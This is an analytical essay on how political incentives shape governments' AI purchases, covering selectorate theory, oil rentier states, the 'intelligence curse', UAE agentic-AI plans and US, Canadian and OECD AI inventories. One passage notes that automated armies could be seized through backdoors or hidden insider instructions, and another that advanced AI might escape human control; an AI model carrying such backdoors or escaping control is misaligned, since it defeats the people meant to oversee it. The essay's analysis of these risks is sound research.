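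*Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), by Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who developed the theory, accepted the statistical criticism and ran new tests without the faulty method. Coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public goods and private rewards, and for 25 of them it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) later built a finer measure from V-Dem, a large dataset on political institutions, and compared it with eight standard indicators of regime type on 30 measures of government policy. The new measure generally did better, even among democracies alone and among non-democracies alone. This is encouraging because a crude contrast between free and unfree countries can't produce that result.

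Both defences come from the theory's own authors, and a correlation doesn't show what would happen if a country's coalition grew. Still, given the later results, coalition size is a reasonable guide to broad patterns in policy, though a much poorer guide to any one purchase. The tests cover things like schools and corruption rather than AI, and nobody publishes a list of the supporters a dictator needs. A five-point scale is too coarse to distinguish a ruler who needs 3,000 supporters from one who needs 5,000. The model also treats supporters as interchangeable, but a general with loyal troops may keep his power under the next ruler and so have less to fear from defecting.

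### Democracies and the people outside the coalition

A democratic leader needs far more than 4,000 supporters in a country of 100,000. Even a party that wins just over half the districts, each by a narrow margin, needs about a quarter of the votes. The theory therefore predicts that democratic leaders will pay for forecasts. It doesn't predict that they will avoid buying AI for control, because voters want to be safe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues count national security as a public good, and cameras that reduce crime could win votes as clean water does.

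The more worrying case is control aimed at people whose support the leader doesn't need. In the model, people outside the coalition get only public goods. The model doesn't include policies that harm a particular group, but we can add one. Suppose a face-recognition system costing 200 makes each of a leader's 51,000 coalition members feel safer by an amount worth 0.01, or 510 in total. The system also leads police to stop 5,000 foreign residents repeatedly, which does harm of 1 to each of them, or 5,000 in total. The leader will still buy it, although the harm is nearly ten times the benefit. The same leader will also buy the forecasts, which are worth 2,550 to the coalition. A democracy can therefore buy too much control without giving up any decentralised uses.

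Elections protect some outsiders better than others. A voter in today's majority may be in the minority after the next election, so she has a selfish reason to oppose a system that the other party could use against her. Few citizens expect to become foreigners, so few have the same reason to oppose a system used only on foreigners. Prisoners and asylum seekers are in a similarly weak position, and Fourcade and Gordon's point about who appears in government data suggests that officials will often have detailed records on both.

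*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) studies authoritarian practices, which can occur in any country, instead of classifying whole regimes. That approach suits AI purchases better than a democracy score does. When a democracy buys a control system, it helps to ask whether the people it will mostly be used to watch can vote, and whether any voters expect to be in their position.

Requiring a larger majority to take office doesn't necessarily reduce private rewards. If a challenger needs two-thirds of the selectorate, the incumbent can survive by holding just over one-third. The model then predicts more private rewards, because the leader has to please fewer people.

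### Can AI replace loyal officials?

The 2,000 soldiers, police and officials in the earlier example can refuse orders as well as collect rewards. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments have served their people partly because they needed them to work, pay taxes, fight and run offices. Even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces. A government that antagonises those forces, or badly harms the part of the population they come from, risks a coup or having nobody willing to defend it.

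AI could weaken these limits by doing the work of police and soldiers and by detecting unrest early. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to find this attractive. AI systems that a state can control won't take bribes, build their own power bases or object to orders on moral grounds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the argument to dictators, who have always needed a coalition to administer the state and prevent uprisings. A dictator whose drones and robots followed every order would no longer need one for those purposes. In selectorate terms, W would shrink to the few people who could still stop the machines.

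Those few people could be a serious problem for the dictator. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also warns that automated armies could make coups more likely, because someone might take control of them through a backdoor, a cyberattack or instructions hidden by an insider. A ruler with a robot army may have to worry about a single engineer, rather than a conspiracy among 2,000 officers. Engineers who can run such a system may also be scarce. If the ruler needs 20 of them and the country has only 40, W/S among them is one half, and they can bargain much harder than officers whom the ruler could replace from many volunteers.

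*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because machines can only simulate loyalty, autonomous agents may act against the regime, and automation will leave many citizens redundant and resentful. The first point seems weak, since a ruler needs obedience more than sincerity, and many human officials fake their loyalty too. It is uncertain whether autonomous agents will reliably obey. Resentful citizens are dangerous only if the machines can't contain them, which is in dispute.

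Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that loses power with little resistance. New technology has often provoked organised resistance, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, with Europe's labour protections, for example, absorbing some of the shock. Jedlička concedes that revolts like the machine-breakers' often had only a short-lived direct effect, so they are a poor precedent for success. The machine-breakers also faced a state that depended on human soldiers, so we can't infer from their history what happens once a state no longer does. But the objection is important for timing, because officials and skilled workers could organise while the government still needs them, and a government that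 expected this might automate more slowly or offer them something in return.

Tom Davidson makes a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that if AI systems do what their owners want, the people in formal control of governments and AI companies will keep their power, so power will become concentrated rather than lost by everyone. He also thinks people could deal with many of the problems as they appear. Kulveit replies in *Also very rough response* that formal power can become empty, as it has for the British king, even though officials still do a great deal in his name. He expects government AI to serve the interests of institutions, even if that means bypassing the people nominally in charge. Another participant in the exchange answers that kings didn't lose power through subtle drift, since Charles I was executed and later monarchs gave way partly because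 they knew what had happened to others.

This disagreement matters less for government purchases than for humanity's future. Davidson agrees that a state may care less about its citizens once it no longer needs their work. That alone would make it less interested in crop forecasts, whether a president or a machine bureaucracy ends up with the power. Davidson is confident that people can respond later, but by then those with the most reason to object may have lost the jobs that gave them leverage.

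Davidson suggests that AI systems representing each person's political interests could help with oversight. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* replies that millions of such systems, each pursuing one user's aims, may coordinate badly against the systems of states and companies. It concludes that people would also need institutions designed to protect their influence. Giving every farmer a capable assistant through decentralised AI could therefore improve her harvest without giving her more say over what the government buys.

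Much of this concerns machines that could run most of a security force, not software that matches faces at an airport. If officers still decide whom to detain, the software makes them more effective, but the government still needs them. A purchase is more worrying if it lets a few people use force without anyone else's cooperation. The contract may show whether it does, by specifying who must approve an action and who can switch the system off. Staffing figures can help too, though a police force that shrinks after buying AI may only be saving money.

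## Predicting purchases from where revenue comes from

Selectorate theory takes a leader's budget as given and predicts how the leader will divide it. But a ruler who taxes farmers has a reason to want good harvests even if no farmer belongs to the winning coalition, while a ruler who sells oil can stay rich through a bad harvest. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a state that lives mostly on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxing its people.

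### Living on rent

Rent, in economics, is income above the cost of producing something. If a barrel of oil costs $15 to pump and sells for $70, most of the remaining $55 is rent. The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy introduced the modern idea of a rentier state in 1970 while describing Iran under the Shah (Chirkova 2017, *How Institutions Affect Development in Resource-Based Economies*). He meant a state that receives substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments. In 1987, Hazem Beblawi narrowed the definition to states that receive the rents directly and where only a few people help to generate them (Ross 2001, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*). A copper exporter can meet that definition, but a coffee exporter usually can't, because growing coffee takes many workers and the money reaches private growers before the state.

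Such income could protect a ruler in several ways. The government can tax people lightly, which gives them less reason to ask what it does with the money. Clase (2026), in *The "Resource Curse"*, reports that for each additional 1 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) a country earns from resources, its tax revenue is lower by 0.2 percent of GDP. At that rate, a country earning 30 percent of its GDP from oil would collect 6 percent of GDP less in tax than a country with no resource income. The government can also spend the money on patronage, such as public jobs, pensions and cheap fuel. Chirkova cites a World Bank estimate that up to 80 percent of Gulf citizens held public-sector jobs in the 1990s. Or it can spend the money on force, as Ross says the Republic of Congo's government did when it used an oil boom in the 1990s to build up the army and train a special presidential guard.

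These mechanisms don't all lead to the same AI purchases. A government that hardly taxes anyone has little need for AI for collecting taxes. Patronage could take the form of generous digital services or contracts for the ruler's friends, and spending on force could go to surveillance cameras.

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare two rentier states with very different welfare outcomes, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from resources between 1995 and 2014, and in each country one autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109, and the country had hardly any state apart from the security services. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers pay for welfare when they face a credible threat, and otherwise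 keep more of the money for themselves. So we can't predict from oil revenue alone whether a ruler will buy surveillance cameras or fund clinics.

### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

The main statistical studies test whether oil makes countries less democratic, so they are only an indirect test of whether the theory predicts purchases. Ross used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997, with a democracy score from 0 to 10 and oil exports as a share of GDP. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, and how democratic each country had been five years earlier. Dependence on oil at the level of Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 was associated with a democracy score 1.5 points lower. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not, as we would expect from Beblawi's definition.

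Ross found more mixed evidence for the mechanisms. Countries that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and controlling for those taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 percent. But the effect of taxes faded within two or three years. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces, and ethnic tension didn't explain why. Yet they didn't have more soldiers relative to their workforce, and military spending accounted for only about 6 percent of oil's effect. The analysis of military spending is the closest Ross came to testing whether oil pays for control, though military budgets are a poor measure of control.

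A bigger problem is that Saudi Arabia differs from Sweden in many ways besides oil, and no list of controls can cover them all. Comparing each country only with itself over time removes lasting differences, such as culture and colonial history. Ross reports in a footnote that when he tried this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo applied that remedy in their 2011 challenge. Using data from 1800 to 2006, they tested whether countries became less democratic as their resource income rose. Among 53 countries that relied on resources, 8 showed this pattern, 19 showed the opposite, and 26 showed no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no resource curse.

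Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and found a resource curse that began around 1980. For most of the two centuries that Haber and Menaldo covered, rulers had little oil money to use. No country produced $100 of oil per person until 1918, and only four did by 1949. Outside the West, a handful of international companies kept much of the profits at the time. In the 1970s governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms from the companies. By one estimate, the governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

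Andersen and Ross also object that Haber and Menaldo drew conclusions about oil states without comparing those states to a control group. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but after 1980, countries with little or no oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

Andersen and Ross make a stronger case for the timing of the curse than for the size of its effect. A rise of about $2,600 per person in oil income lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the curse began in 1980, or by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. They admit they can't prove that nationalisation caused the change, and they estimate that oil explains only about 4.5 percent of the variation in scores even among authoritarian oil producers. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites a regional exception, Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin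 America have on average been more democratic than their peers.

According to Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, there is still robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. Andersen and Ross note that oil has no average effect on existing democracies, so this claim is easier to defend than the claim that oil makes every country less democratic. If oil revenue influences AI purchases, we should therefore look for it mainly in autocracies.

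### Taxes and bargaining

The theory also covers states that need taxes. Some historians of early modern England and France argue that because people resisted paying, rulers who wanted more tax had to offer them representation. Ross quotes a sceptic, John Waterbury, who thinks heavy taxes in the Middle East produced revolts but no pressure for democracy.

*The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) tested the idea in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government began collecting property tax door to door, and chose at random which of 356 neighbourhoods the collectors would visit. The collectors registered each owner, wrote a tax number on a wall of the house, asked for the money and gave a printed receipt to anyone who paid. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were still supposed to go to the tax ministry to pay. The campaign raised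 the share who paid from 0.1 percent to 11.6 percent.

Congo had postponed its elections indefinitely, so Weigel measured whether people wanted more say in other ways, according to a post on the World Bank's development blog. The government agreed to hold town hall meetings and put out a box for anonymous evaluations of its work. In neighbourhoods without the campaign, 16 percent of people attended a meeting or submitted an evaluation. The campaign raised that by 5 percentage points, or 31 percent, and the effect showed no sign of fading over the following months. The average participant gave up about a day's household income, counting the motorcycle taxi and the lost time.

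People who had paid the tax were no more likely to participate than registered people who hadn't. In the neighbourhoods with the campaign, 86 percent of participants had avoided paying. This is consistent with bargaining, since someone who has already paid has nothing left to withhold. One participant asked why the people of Lukonga should pay taxes when their roads were so bad. The campaign may also have convinced people that the government was now capable enough to be worth lobbying, and Weigel found some evidence for this too.

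This experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than the comparisons between countries, because the collectors visited randomly chosen neighbourhoods. ICTD, a research centre on tax and development, says there is considerable wider evidence for such an effect in developing countries. But Weigel measured what citizens asked for, so we don't learn whether the government repaired any roads. Collectors also registered people and demanded money on the same visit, so the experiment can't separate the effect of registration from the effect of the demand for money.

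The number on the wall clearly increased legibility, and it came with more political participation. An AI system might not have the same effect. Software that identifies owners from existing records could bring in the same money without home visits, and people who barely notice a tax may not feel the government owes them something for it.

### When forecasts pay for themselves

In the earlier example, crop forecasts cost 200 and bring farmers 5,000, but a leader with only 1,000 supporters prefers to hand out cash. That example left out tax. If the state takes a share t of the farmers' gain, it receives 5,000 × t, which is more than the forecasts cost if t is above 4 percent. An autocrat who takes 10 percent receives 500, and so buys the forecasts even without caring about farmers. A rentier who takes 2 percent receives 100 and doesn't buy them.

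The 4 percent threshold counts only revenue. The leader's supporters also gain about 50 from the forecasts, which lowers the threshold to about 3 percent. Impatience raises the threshold because the tax arrives after the harvest. On revenue alone, a ruler who values next year's money at half of this year's needs to take 8 percent of the gain. Fear of losing office can raise the threshold further. A fearful ruler might value the surveillance system in the earlier example at 800 and, if able to afford only one purchase, would choose forecasts only if the state took more than about 15 percent of the gain.

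These thresholds depend on the state's share of the extra harvest, not on how much oil it has. An oil-rich government that took 10 percent of the extra harvest would still make a profit of 300 by buying the forecasts. Oil discourages the purchase only by letting the government get by on low taxes, or without the records and staff to collect higher ones.

Making people more legible can give a state a reason to pay for decentralised uses, so a need for taxes may not lead governments to buy useful tools instead of keeping track of people. Suppose the state takes only 2 percent because it doesn't know who farms which field. If it buys software that finds fields in satellite images and matches them to owners, its share rises to 6 percent. The forecasts would then bring in 300 for a cost of 200, so the government buys them too.

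The farmers may gain little, or even lose. If their existing harvest is worth 100,000, the higher rate costs them another 4,000 on crops they would have grown anyway. After they also pay tax on the 5,000 gain, they keep only 700 of it. If their existing harvest is worth 150,000, they would be worse off than before the government's purchase.

The government can also spend the proceeds on control. At a rate of 10 percent, the profit of 300 on the forecasts would pay for the surveillance system, which costs 200. In that case farm AI and surveillance would grow together.

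We learn more by looking at what a state wants to know. A government that needs taxes wants records of land, income and sales. A rentier state can do without many of these records but may still want to know who is organising against it. An oil state with excellent surveillance cameras and a poor land register would fit the theory well.

### The intelligence curse

In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied the rentier argument to AI in a series of essays. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they think governments look after people partly because they need them, but their essays focus on the need for revenue. If AI could do nearly every job better and more cheaply, states could raise revenue by taxing AI companies and the firms that use their systems. Governments would spend less on schools and roads because these would no longer pay for themselves through a more productive workforce, and people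 without wages would have little to bargain with.

Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse. They expect it to be stronger than the oil version because AI keeps improving, doesn't run out, and could replace the soldiers and officials whom oil states still need.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and about 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. They would see a rise in AI companies' share of government revenue towards those oil levels as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun.

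That is a crude measure, since oil-rich Norway is one of the best-governed countries in the world. Drago and Laine say this is because Norway had a strong democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil. Clase describes a 2026 mathematical model by Nusrat Molla and colleagues in which places with more education and stronger social ties before extraction begins are much more likely to escape the curse. If the same holds for AI, a country's institutions before the money arrives may matter more than the share of revenue that AI eventually supplies.

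One critic of the comparison with oil objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for their histories to show what good institutions do. The published reply relied partly on Terry Lynn Karl, who argues that countries that depend on the same export develop similar states unless they had built strong ones beforehand. It also cited nineteenth-century Peru, which abolished other taxes when it could live on exports of guano, a fertiliser, and failed to modernise its tax system. These cases make the mechanism more plausible, but they don't provide the control group the critic was in effect asking for.

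Andersen and Ross's work suggests asking instead who would receive the profits from AI. Oil began to help autocrats stay in power only after their governments took most of the profits from foreign companies. If a government's citizens lost their jobs to foreign AI and it couldn't tax the companies supplying that AI, it would have no rents to fund itself and would be poor.

Another critic thought economic incentives act too slowly to be the main danger, and that people are more likely to lose power through AI-assisted coups, propaganda or lobbying. The reply was that coups and lobbying become easier once most people have no economic role. A more basic objection is that AI able to run the whole economy could also build weapons, and might escape human control before governments had time to neglect their citizens. Drago and Laine agree that such systems would be dangerous, but answer that if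 humanity avoids that disaster, it will still need to have prepared for the other dangers.

The crop example also shows that the argument is incomplete, because a large new source of revenue is not enough to produce the curse. The forecasts pay for themselves as long as farmers grow crops that the government taxes, however much money it also gets from AI companies. For the curse to occur, people must also produce too little to be worth taxing, or the government must stop bothering to tax them.

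Eibl and Hertog's account suggests that a frightened ruler might pay for clinics even then. Drago and Laine doubt this would last, because a ruler can take back what he conceded out of fear, and better surveillance would leave him with less to fear. We can test that part of their argument well before AI can do every job. If it is right, autocrats who acquire effective surveillance should later spend less on the public than similar autocrats who don't.

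### Government AI in the United Arab Emirates

The Gulf monarchies are an obvious place to test these predictions. Ross lists the United Arab Emirates (UAE) among the states where oil has at times supplied more than half of government revenue. The UAE's most prominent AI programme is administrative, whereas a crude version of rentier theory would predict that its government buys cameras and neglects everything else.

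The UAE wants AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to take over half of government operations, services and tasks within two years. More than 100 federal officials attended a workshop on the plan in August 2026 (*UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, 2026). The plan follows directives from the president (TAG 91.1, *UAE Government accelerates adoption of Agentic AI*). In October, Dubai, one of the seven emirates, launched a programme to assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 government bodies (The National, *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services*, 2026).

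In November the UAE government announced 17 partners for the federal effort, including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*). They have joined FedAI, a shared platform on which ministries can build and run agents inside secure government infrastructure (Faisal, 2026, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*). Nine technology companies will also support a programme to train more than 80,000 government employees (Ata, 2026, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*).

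These plans count against the crude prediction but fit several better ones. A ruler who buys loyalty with oil money has good reason to pay for fast, convenient services. The UAE has also become less of a pure rentier because it introduced a value-added tax in 2018 and a general tax on company profits in 2023. Private-sector growth now brings the state some tax revenue, so speeding up businesses' dealings with officials could partly pay for itself. A government that only wanted cheaper administration might also buy the same agents.

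Andersen and Ross's point about control groups applies here too. OECD members get most of their revenue from taxes, and the OECD's collection of government AI uses also leaned towards public services. The UAE's plans are not evidence that oil revenue influences AI purchases in either direction unless oil states turn out to buy different AI from comparable states without oil.

Public jobs are a better test. If a Gulf ruler distributes oil money partly through government salaries, giving half of the government's work to AI agents threatens that arrangement. Rentier theory predicts that citizens will keep their posts even when agents do much of the work, whereas a government trying to save money would let the payroll shrink. Training 80,000 employees is consistent with either prediction. Payroll figures for 2028 that count citizens and foreigners separately would be much more useful for telling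 them apart.

We can't tell from the announcements what share of Emirati AI is for control. They concern offices and public services, and a government has little reason to advertise its intelligence systems in the same programme. They also give targets and partners but not contract values. Descriptions of the target vary too. The August launch covered operations, services and tasks, and Faisal writes of sectors, services and processes. The Arabic article *Omar Al Olama* (Khalil, 2026) reports that the country's AI minister spoke in October only of federal services. The difference matters because agents could handle half of the services on a list while doing far less than half of the work.

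FedAI's users are government bodies, so it is not a decentralised use. Residents may get permits faster, but they don't decide what the agents do. We also can't generalise from the UAE to the whole Gulf, just as we couldn't generalise from Oman to Equatorial Guinea.

A better test would use falls in the world oil price that a government did little to cause. If revenue drives purchases, a fall should push oil states towards AI that collects taxes or helps taxable businesses grow, more than it pushes similar states without oil. If oil states instead protect spending on surveillance while cutting services, that would suggest their rulers put control first.

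## Counting what governments buy

Checking whether oil states protect surveillance when money runs short would require sorting their AI by purpose, and few governments publish enough detail for that. The United States publishes enough to try, and its federal AI inventory is good enough to test the claim that most government AI is for control. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a study of how organisations use AI, is too generous in treating the inventory as close to a census on the grounds that agencies have to report whatever AI they use.

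### What agencies report

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent rebuild of OMB's file for 2025, lists 3,611 entries, each under a topic the agency chose. Science is the most common topic with 758 entries, followed by administration (424), IT (394), law enforcement (285, or about 8 percent of the list) and health (272). Two departments account for nearly all the law-enforcement entries. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 86 at Homeland Security, 36 percent of that department's entries, and 170 at the Justice Department, 54 percent of its entries. Together, these law-enforcement uses make up 7 percent of the whole list.

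The law-enforcement category only roughly matches control. According to Hansen, a reporter at the news site MeriTalk, the FBI's entries in that category include language translation as well as tools that track vehicles. Control systems can also be listed under other topics. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) describes software at the immigration service that flags asylum applications for extra scrutiny, which an agency could plausibly list under benefits or services. Many entries have no topic. The topic counts in AI Analytics' table add up to 2,865, which leaves out 746 entries, about a fifth of the list.

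We can get round these problems by deliberately overcounting control systems. If we count every entry from Homeland Security and Justice as control, including their office chatbots, and add the 29 or so law-enforcement entries from other agencies and all 56 entries on processing benefits, we get at most 637 entries, or 18 percent. Adding all 746 entries without a topic and the 173 that agencies labelled "other" brings the total to 1,556, or 43 percent, which is still below half. For the share claim to be true, at least 250 more control systems would have to be listed under headings like science and IT, or agencies would have to have left a great many off the list.

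### What agencies leave out

Agencies have more reason to conceal control systems than document summarisers, so omissions probably make control uses look less common than they are. According to Mackler, records that campaign groups obtained through a lawsuit show that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports that Homeland Security's inspector general found the department had at first omitted 66 uses, including ICE's face-recognition system. The inventories also don't cover AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, according to Brookings.

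If every law-enforcement office had hidden as large a share of its systems as ICE did, the true number would be about 520 instead of 285, and law enforcement would make up 14 percent of the slightly longer list. To reach half, it would need 3,326 systems, nearly twelve times as many as agencies reported. That is hard to believe of civilian police and border agencies, though not of the intelligence agencies, which don't report at all. The inventory is strong evidence against the share claim for the civilian government, but it doesn't cover the secret part.

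The stage of each project matters too. AI Analytics counts 1,040 entries as deployed, 1,479 as in development or being acquired, 440 as pilots and 314 as retired. Hansen reports that law enforcement accounts for about 62 percent of the Justice Department's deployed uses, compared with 54 percent of all its entries, because most of the pilots and unfinished projects are for administration and IT. The higher figure better reflects what the department does to people today. Across the whole government, law enforcement would make up at most 27 percent of deployed systems, if all 285 of its entries were in operation.

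### Counting by stakes

The high-impact label is a rough way to weight a system that identifies suspects more heavily than one that edits meeting notes. Of the 445 high-impact entries, 215 belong to Veterans Affairs, 114 to Justice and 55 to Homeland Security. The Veterans Affairs systems include one that summarises clinical data and a voice bot for a call centre, according to Government Executive. A bad clinical summary could lead a doctor to harm a patient, but the system that writes it is not a tool for controlling people.

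Law enforcement accounts for 130 of the 445 high-impact entries (29 percent), compared with 8 percent of the full list. Nearly half of law-enforcement entries are high-impact, while fewer than one in ten of the others are. The US government reports few control systems, but they are much more likely than its other systems to be used for serious decisions about people.

Agencies assign the label themselves, and they have a reason to use it sparingly. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) explains that agencies must answer questions about safeguards only for uses that carry the label, and that they have left many of those questions blank. The threshold also rose in 2025, since the two earlier labels had covered any AI that significantly influenced an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that 32 had lost their label, including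 nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department, while eight had gained one.

Agencies classified another 110 entries as uses that OMB presumes are high-impact but that officials have decided are not. Homeland Security had 46 of these among its active uses, almost as many as the 51 it did label high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One is ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps deportation officers extract information from records such as warrants. The department says ELITE is not high-impact because it only outputs standardised addresses, but officers need an address to go and arrest someone.

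Offices also label similar uses differently. ICE tended to use the exempt category when AI was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection kept the high-impact label for similar uses. Two offices at the Justice Department gave opposite labels to what looks like the same tool, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. If we trust the agencies' judgement, control makes up under a third of the high-stakes uses, but the share could be as high as 43 percent (240 out of 555) if all 110 exempted entries were really high-impact law enforcement.

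Neither count includes how many people a system affects or what it costs, because OMB's reporting form has no fields for this information. We have to use the contracts to find the cost.

### Following the money

The Defense Department accounts for 98.9 percent of the potential value of the AI contracts that Denford and colleagues analysed, up from 76 percent in their 2022 study and 95 percent in 2024. It accounts for a smaller share of the contracts themselves, 1,319 of 1,743, or 76 percent. All other agencies together account for only about $1.1 billion in potential value. A new $500 million civilian surveillance programme would be very large by their standards but would make up only about half of one percent of the total potential value.

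The study's results also depend on how contracts are described. Denford and colleagues searched contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI", so they would miss a face-matching licence that an agency described only as biometrics. They would include a contract for something quite different if the vendor had put "AI" in its title.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), counts money the government has committed. In 2024 that was $810 million in contracts and "other transaction" agreements, a more flexible way of buying. Defense accounted for 74 percent, the Treasury for 7.2 percent, Veterans Affairs for 5.1 percent and Homeland Security for 3.35 percent. Excluding Defense, the Treasury made up 28 percent of the total and Homeland Security 13 percent. The report doesn't list Justice separately, but even if all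 the spending by unlisted agencies were Justice's, Justice and Homeland Security together would make up only 31 percent of civilian spending.

The government committed about $5 billion in AI-related grants in 2024, more than six times what it committed through contracts and other agreements. Most of the grant money came from the health department and the National Science Foundation, so including it lowers Defense's share from 74 percent to roughly 12 percent. Grants belong in a count of the AI that governments pay for but not the AI that they use, because a university that receives a grant to study AI isn't running a government system. Some grants may also support decentralised uses.

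| What we count | Largest category or buyer | Law enforcement, or the nearest available figure |
|---|---|---|
| All inventory entries, 2025 | Science, 21 percent | 8 percent |
| High-impact entries, 2025 | Veterans Affairs, 48 percent | 29 percent |
| Potential value of contracts, late 2023 to early 2026 | Defense, 98.9 percent | At most 1.1 percent, for all other agencies together |
| Money committed to contracts and similar agreements, 2024 | Defense, 74 percent | At most 8 percent, for Homeland Security and all unlisted agencies |
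| The same, plus grants | Health and Human Services, 36 percent | At most about 4 percent |

These figures differ because they measure different things. A count of entries shows how many uses for AI officials have thought of. Software for summarising reports is cheap and easy to try, so it accounts for many entries. High-impact entries are concentrated in places where mistakes hurt people, such as hospitals and prisons. Spending is concentrated on systems that are expensive to build, and a weapons programme can cost more than all the civil service's chatbots combined.

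### Why military spending is a separate matter

Adding the Defense Department's 98.9 percent to the police total would be a mistake, because control depends on whom a system is used on. Software that helps a drone find a target abroad, or predicts when an aircraft engine will fail, is not used on the American public.

Military AI can still be used for domestic control, because soldiers sometimes police their own country and an army can share its data with the police. Denford and colleagues describe a dispute in early 2026, when the AI company Anthropic refused to let its tools be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the defense secretary labelled the company a supply chain risk. The dispute is a reason to examine particular contracts closely, but it doesn't show how much of the $90.7 billion, if any, would pay for watching Americans, and Denford and colleagues don't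 sort the contracts by purpose.

A sensible rule is to report military AI in its own row and move a contract into the control row only if there is evidence that the system will be used on the country's residents, such as a domestic data source or deployment. In a country where the army routinely runs checkpoints and breaks up protests, it would be more reasonable to count military contracts as control unless there is evidence that the system won't be used on residents.

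### Comparing one year with another

Government Executive reports that the inventory grew by 105 percent in 2025, from 1,757 entries, while Brookings puts the growth at 69 percent, which implies about 2,133 entries in 2024. Both calculations are correct, but they start from different 2024 totals. The lower total most likely comes from an earlier version of the 2024 list, since OMB's page for the *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) gives a summary dated 23 January 2025. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) also notes that the 2024 list now holds more than 2,000 uses, so the 69 percent figure is the better one.

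Even that overstates how fast the government adopted AI. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman attributed the rise to a change in reporting, mainly the inclusion of research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the list grew by 51 percent. NASA's entries also made science the largest category. Law enforcement's share fell between the two years because NASA reported more fully, so the fall isn't evidence that the government was losing interest in control. The categories changed as well. The most common one in 2024, "mission enabling", could describe almost anything.

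### Registers in other countries

Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 systems and found that 86 percent were for internal use, meaning that government employees use them. Those employees include border officers. One border agency system, SSAName3, flags high-risk travellers and goods, and it draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. So we can't tell from the fact that officials use a system whether they use it to process paperwork or to assess people.

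The data sources are more informative. Only 21.4 percent of the Canadian systems use personal information, and another 24.4 percent don't specify their data. If controlling individuals generally requires personal information, at most about 46 percent of the systems could be for control. The real figure is probably much lower, since paying benefits also requires personal information. But only 42 of Canada's more than 200 departments and agencies appear in the register. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) explains that the first version draws on existing government data. A missing agency may therefore have no AI, or it may not have been in the earlier records.

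The OECD's 2025 review covers 200 cases that its staff found through desk research, meetings with officials and an open call for innovations, which favours projects that governments are proud of. The OECD warns that the findings can't be generalised to all government AI. They are more useful for showing what is rare. Only 4 percent of the cases, or about eight, could help citizens, businesses or civil society pursue their own aims, and the OECD describes efforts to empower these groups as limited. One of these cases is a chatbot in Jakarta that prompts residents to report floods on social media and puts the reports on a free public map. Its use rises by 2,000 percent during major floods.

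The 4 percent may understate decentralised uses in general, because the OECD says they could be more common in sectors it left out, such as agriculture and education. Its selection would tend to miss projects like India's monsoon forecast. The American inventory can't resolve this, because its topics don't separate tools for outsiders from other public services.

A quarter of the OECD's cases involve detecting improper transactions or risks to integrity. In Chile, for example, the public procurement agency uses language models to look for irregularities in government purchases. This may count as control, since a supplier could be investigated as a result. But the targets include officials and their contractors, and the public benefits from oversight of them, so it makes sense to put such systems on a separate line within control.

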